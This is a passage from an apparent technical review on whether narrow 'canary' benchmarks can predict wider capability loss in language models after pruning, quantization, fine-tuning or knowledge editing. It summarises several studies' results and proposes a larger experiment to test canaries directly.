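Cheng and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a test of canaries. Using six models at five pruning levels, they predicted the performance loss on one benchmark from the loss on another, for models or pruning levels left out of the fit. Losses on MATH-500 predicted losses on GSM8K better than losses in programming or multi-hop questions did. Similarly, losses on other multi-hop questions best predicted multi-hop losses. But a different skill predicted programming losses at least as well as another programming benchmark did.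 A narrow test therefore mainly predicted losses in its own skill, with some overlap between skills.

The curve kept its shape in new settings, but its coefficients had to be refitted. After refitting on 12 measurements per skill, the formula predicted losses in unseen versions of OLMo 2 with average errors of 0.017 nats in mathematics and 0.020 in programming. With the coefficients from Pythia, the errors were 0.72 and 1.88, much larger than the 0.08 and 0.09 from predicting no damage at all. Switching the pruning method to Wanda caused a similar failure.

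A single mild test could not replace the refitting. With 10% of the weights removed, the typical change was only 0.013 nats, and using that first change to set the scale for a new model amplified the noise. A canary that relies on the earliest signs of damage has the same problem.

Forecasts of accuracy are even rougher. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) reports errors of 0.09 to 0.12 on unseen architectures. When Cheng and colleagues applied the same kind of formula to four models, leaving out each in turn, the average error was 14.5 percentage points. The formula predicted that Qwen3-4B would score 24% in mathematics with 20% of its weights removed, but the model scored 84%.

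### Why equal severity can mean different losses

A second formula from Cheng and colleagues explains why no measure of overall severity can settle the matter. If compression shifts the logits by r, the loss on the right token y changes by approximately

ΔL ≈ (E[r] − r(y)) + ½ Var(r)

where the average E and the variance use the original model's probabilities. The variance term is roughly the KL divergence. The term in brackets depends on whether the shift favours the right token. It averages out over text that follows the original model's own probabilities, but it need not do so over the answers to a particular kind of question. Two compressed models with equal KL divergence can therefore lose different amounts of the same skill. For changes below about 0.1 nats, the median error of this approximation was under 5%.

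When a model is pruned, a choice that reduces the loss of one skill can increase the loss of another. Many pruning methods use a small sample of text to decide which weights to keep. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) compared 15 sources for that sample. Models pruned using sources with higher perplexity tended to retain more of their performance on general tests but less in mathematics and programming. An engineer who used a mathematics canary to choose the sample could therefore end up with a model that was worse at most other things.

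Results for fine-tuning are also mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence explained most of the variation in forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between the two on one set of new facts, but often a negative one on a set of biomedical questions. Each comparison used only six versions, so this is weak evidence that the relation depends on the training data.

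*Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found that pruning tends to do more harm on difficult tasks, where answers are long and the original model is often wrong. This pattern did not always hold when the researchers removed whole experts, the parallel subnetworks that share the model's work, from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

### A thousand edits and the same MMLU score

Anand makes the strongest case against relying on one familiar score, using LoRA edits that left Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MMLU score unchanged. The main experiment used 174 facts that the model knew reliably and whose subjects appeared in none of the 1,000 edits. For each fact, Anand gave the model passages that agreed with its answer or contradicted it. Some contradictions were genuine updates, and others were false claims, with or without an appeal to authority.

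A system with reliable confidence scores can decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Anand therefore ranked the model's decisions by confidence and calculated the error rate among the most confident ones, then recalculated it as less confident decisions were added, until all were included. The last column of the table shows how much the average of these error rates rose.

| Version of the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in error |
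|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.75% | 9.80 | – |
| Random noise as large as the edits | 62.50% | 9.90 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 LoRA edits | 62.75% | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 MEMIT edits | 60.50% | 11.49 | 0.102 |
| Strongest random noise | 37.25% | 25.97 | 0.088 |

The matched noise changed the same layers by the same amount and did almost no harm, so the size of the edits doesn't explain the result. General damage doesn't explain it either, because noise strong enough to cut MMLU by 25 points did less harm to these judgements than either set of edits. LoRA made the model more stubborn and MEMIT made it more credulous, but both left it worse at telling good evidence from bad.

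Perplexity almost tripled in the LoRA version, which would have signaled a problem, but it rose by only 17% in the MEMIT version, which suffered nearly the same harm. The unchanged MMLU score also doesn't rule out a loss of several points on the full benchmark, because all of Anand's MMLU scores are consistent with a test of only 400 questions.

The damage also appeared in a more realistic task, where the model answered each question in its own words after a search program supplied three passages. Each question had a correct document, an outdated one and one written to mislead. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the LoRA edits and to 45.4% after the MEMIT edits. Anand gave every version of the model the same passages, so the search program cannot have caused the difference.

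Anand reports that the probe of conflicting evidence ranked five versions correctly by their accuracy on this task. It did not settle close cases, since the LoRA version had both the slightly higher probe error and the slightly higher accuracy. The probe also did not reliably identify which facts would fail. Given one failing and one surviving fact chosen at random, it identified the failing one 70% of the time after the LoRA edits, compared with 52% for the model's confidence before editing. After the MEMIT edits, the probe was close to chance at 51%, while confidence before editing reached 60%.

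The usual checks on editing missed even a collapse in MMLU scores. Anand ran five pairings of model and method, and in three of them (AlphaEdit on Qwen, MEMIT on Mistral and an aggressive form of LoRA on Mistral) the score fell to about the level of guessing after 1,000 edits. The models still gave the new answer for every edited fact, and locality looked normal. The order of the edits also affected the MMLU score. With AlphaEdit on Qwen, applying the same edits in three different orders led to scores of 27.5%, 24.5% and 51.75%.

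Anand did not test arithmetic, binding or the other candidate canaries, so it is unknown whether performance on any of them would have fallen along with the model's judgement of evidence.

### One threshold, three kinds of failure

Models may fail in different ways even when a weight change has a similar effect on their total scores. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three models at six levels of precision, using file formats common on home computers. The models worked as agents, which call outside tools and act on the results. The requests were in Polish, and the five weather tools had English names. A typical task was to look up a city, find another nearby and send a warning about its weather.

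| Tasks solved (of 67) | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 81% | 54% | 72% | 4% |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | 45% | 51% | 46% | 15% |
| PLLuM-8B | 19% | 22% | 22% | 1% |

All three models collapsed between 3 and 2 bits, although they differed fourfold in ability at 8 bits. The largest model's dip at 4 bits may be due to chance, because it was no longer statistically significant after Prejzner removed near-duplicate tasks and corrected for multiple comparisons.

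At 2 bits, the three models failed in different ways. Bielik-11B often answered without calling any tool. In 37 of its 64 failures it gave a finished answer at the first step, and 15 of those answers repeated the temperature from an example sentence in its instructions. Bielik-Minitron-7B, a pruned and retrained relative, usually kept going, with a median of four steps and about 9,100 tokens per failure. PLLuM-8B mostly produced valid tool calls but used wrong values or the wrong order, as it had at 8 bits. A canary designed around Bielik-11B's failures might not have detected those of Bielik-Minitron-7B.

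An arithmetic canary could not have shown a meaningful drop, because both Bielik models already scored near zero at 8 bits when they had to calculate averages without tools. When the task specified four tool calls to reach the same result, the larger model solved 9 of 10 and the smaller one 7 of 10, if answers in the wrong format count as correct.

The scoring also produced a false early warning. The first version of the test marked an answer wrong if the model had correctly rounded an intermediate result, so performance seemed to collapse between 4 and 3 bits. After Prejzner rewrote the tasks so that rounding made no difference, the collapse appeared at the next step down.

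The threshold probably depends on the quantization method as well as the number of bits. Cheng and colleagues saw 12 of 14 models collapse at 3 bits when they used plain rounding with one scale per row of weights. Prejzner expected agents to fail before general abilities did, but didn't measure general abilities, so that idea remains untested.

### What several canaries could establish

A single canary covers too little, so the natural remedy is to use several. A similar approach works well for comparing different models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two factors explained more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks the models had in common. The researchers could predict a model's other scores from its scores on five benchmarks, with a median error of 3.93 points.

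Scores are harder to predict for damaged copies of one model. Strong and weak models differ widely on almost everything, but a mildly damaged copy may be only two points worse on a few tasks, which is less than the typical error of those predictions. Damage can also break the usual correlations between scores. For example, Anand's LoRA version scored like an intact model on MMLU even though its judgement was impaired.

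Jin and Ren's patterns show what a battery would need. If damage consists of a few patterns with strengths α, then

canary losses = B₁α and other losses = B₂α

where the matrices B₁ and B₂ record how strongly each pattern affects each test. With at least as many suitable canaries as patterns, an engineer could work out α from the first equation and insert it into the second. But B₂ has to be known, and it changes from model to model. After the same pruning, each nat lost in mathematics went with 4.3 nats lost on multi-hop questions in Gemma-4-31B and a gain of 0.5 in Qwen3-0.6B. Measuring B₂ for every new model means running the very tests that the canaries were supposed to save.

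More canaries also mean more false alarms. If each of five canaries flags 10% of undamaged models, and their errors are independent, 41% of undamaged models will be flagged by at least one. Stricter thresholds that lower each canary's rate to 2% would reduce this to 10%, but would miss more real damage.

A battery can establish that particular skills have declined, and the pattern of declines can point to a cause. If short sums hold up while retrieval fails only in long texts, attention over long distances is worth checking. If all five skills decline at once, a problem with the answer format is more likely than separate damage to each skill. On present evidence, a battery can't show that abilities outside it are intact or predict how much they have declined.

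### The missing experiment

A direct test would need many models, many kinds of weight change and tasks that do not resemble the canaries. One design would use 20 original models, four from each of five families. Researchers would alter each model by six methods: ordinary fine-tuning, safety tuning, two kinds of knowledge editing, quantization and pruning. They would apply each method at four mild strengths, producing 480 altered models. The analysis would include only those an engineer might release, for example models whose perplexity rose by less than 15% and whose MMLU score fell by less than two points.

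For each of them, the researchers would record the canary scores, the easily computed measures of severity and the losses on a broad set of other tasks. They would use the same answer formats throughout and rerun the unaltered models to measure noise. For edited models, they would repeat the edits in several orders, since Anand's results varied so much with the order.

The main comparison is between two forecasts of the loss y on other tasks:

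without the canary: y = a + b·s

with the canary: y = a + b·s + g·c

As before, s is the severity and c the canary's loss. The researchers would fit both on four families and five methods, then test them on the remaining family altered by the remaining method. There are 30 such combinations, each with 320 models for fitting and 16 for testing before the exclusions. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) gives a rough guide to how many models are needed. It predicted scores on one benchmark from scores on others, for models that handle images and text, and the error hardly fell beyond 64 training models. Altered copies of the same original are not independent, though, so 320 copies of 16 originals provide less information than 320 separate models would.

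The design should also compare the canary with a random selection of ordinary benchmark questions that takes as long to run. Jin and Ren's 30 examples were random, and random questions beat most of the elaborate methods when the models were unfamiliar. At a minute per model, testing all 480 models on fifty sums each would take about eight hours. A retrieval test with 100 texts of 128,000 tokens would require processing about 6 billion tokens across the 480 models, so it would have to forecast much better than the sums to justify the extra computation.
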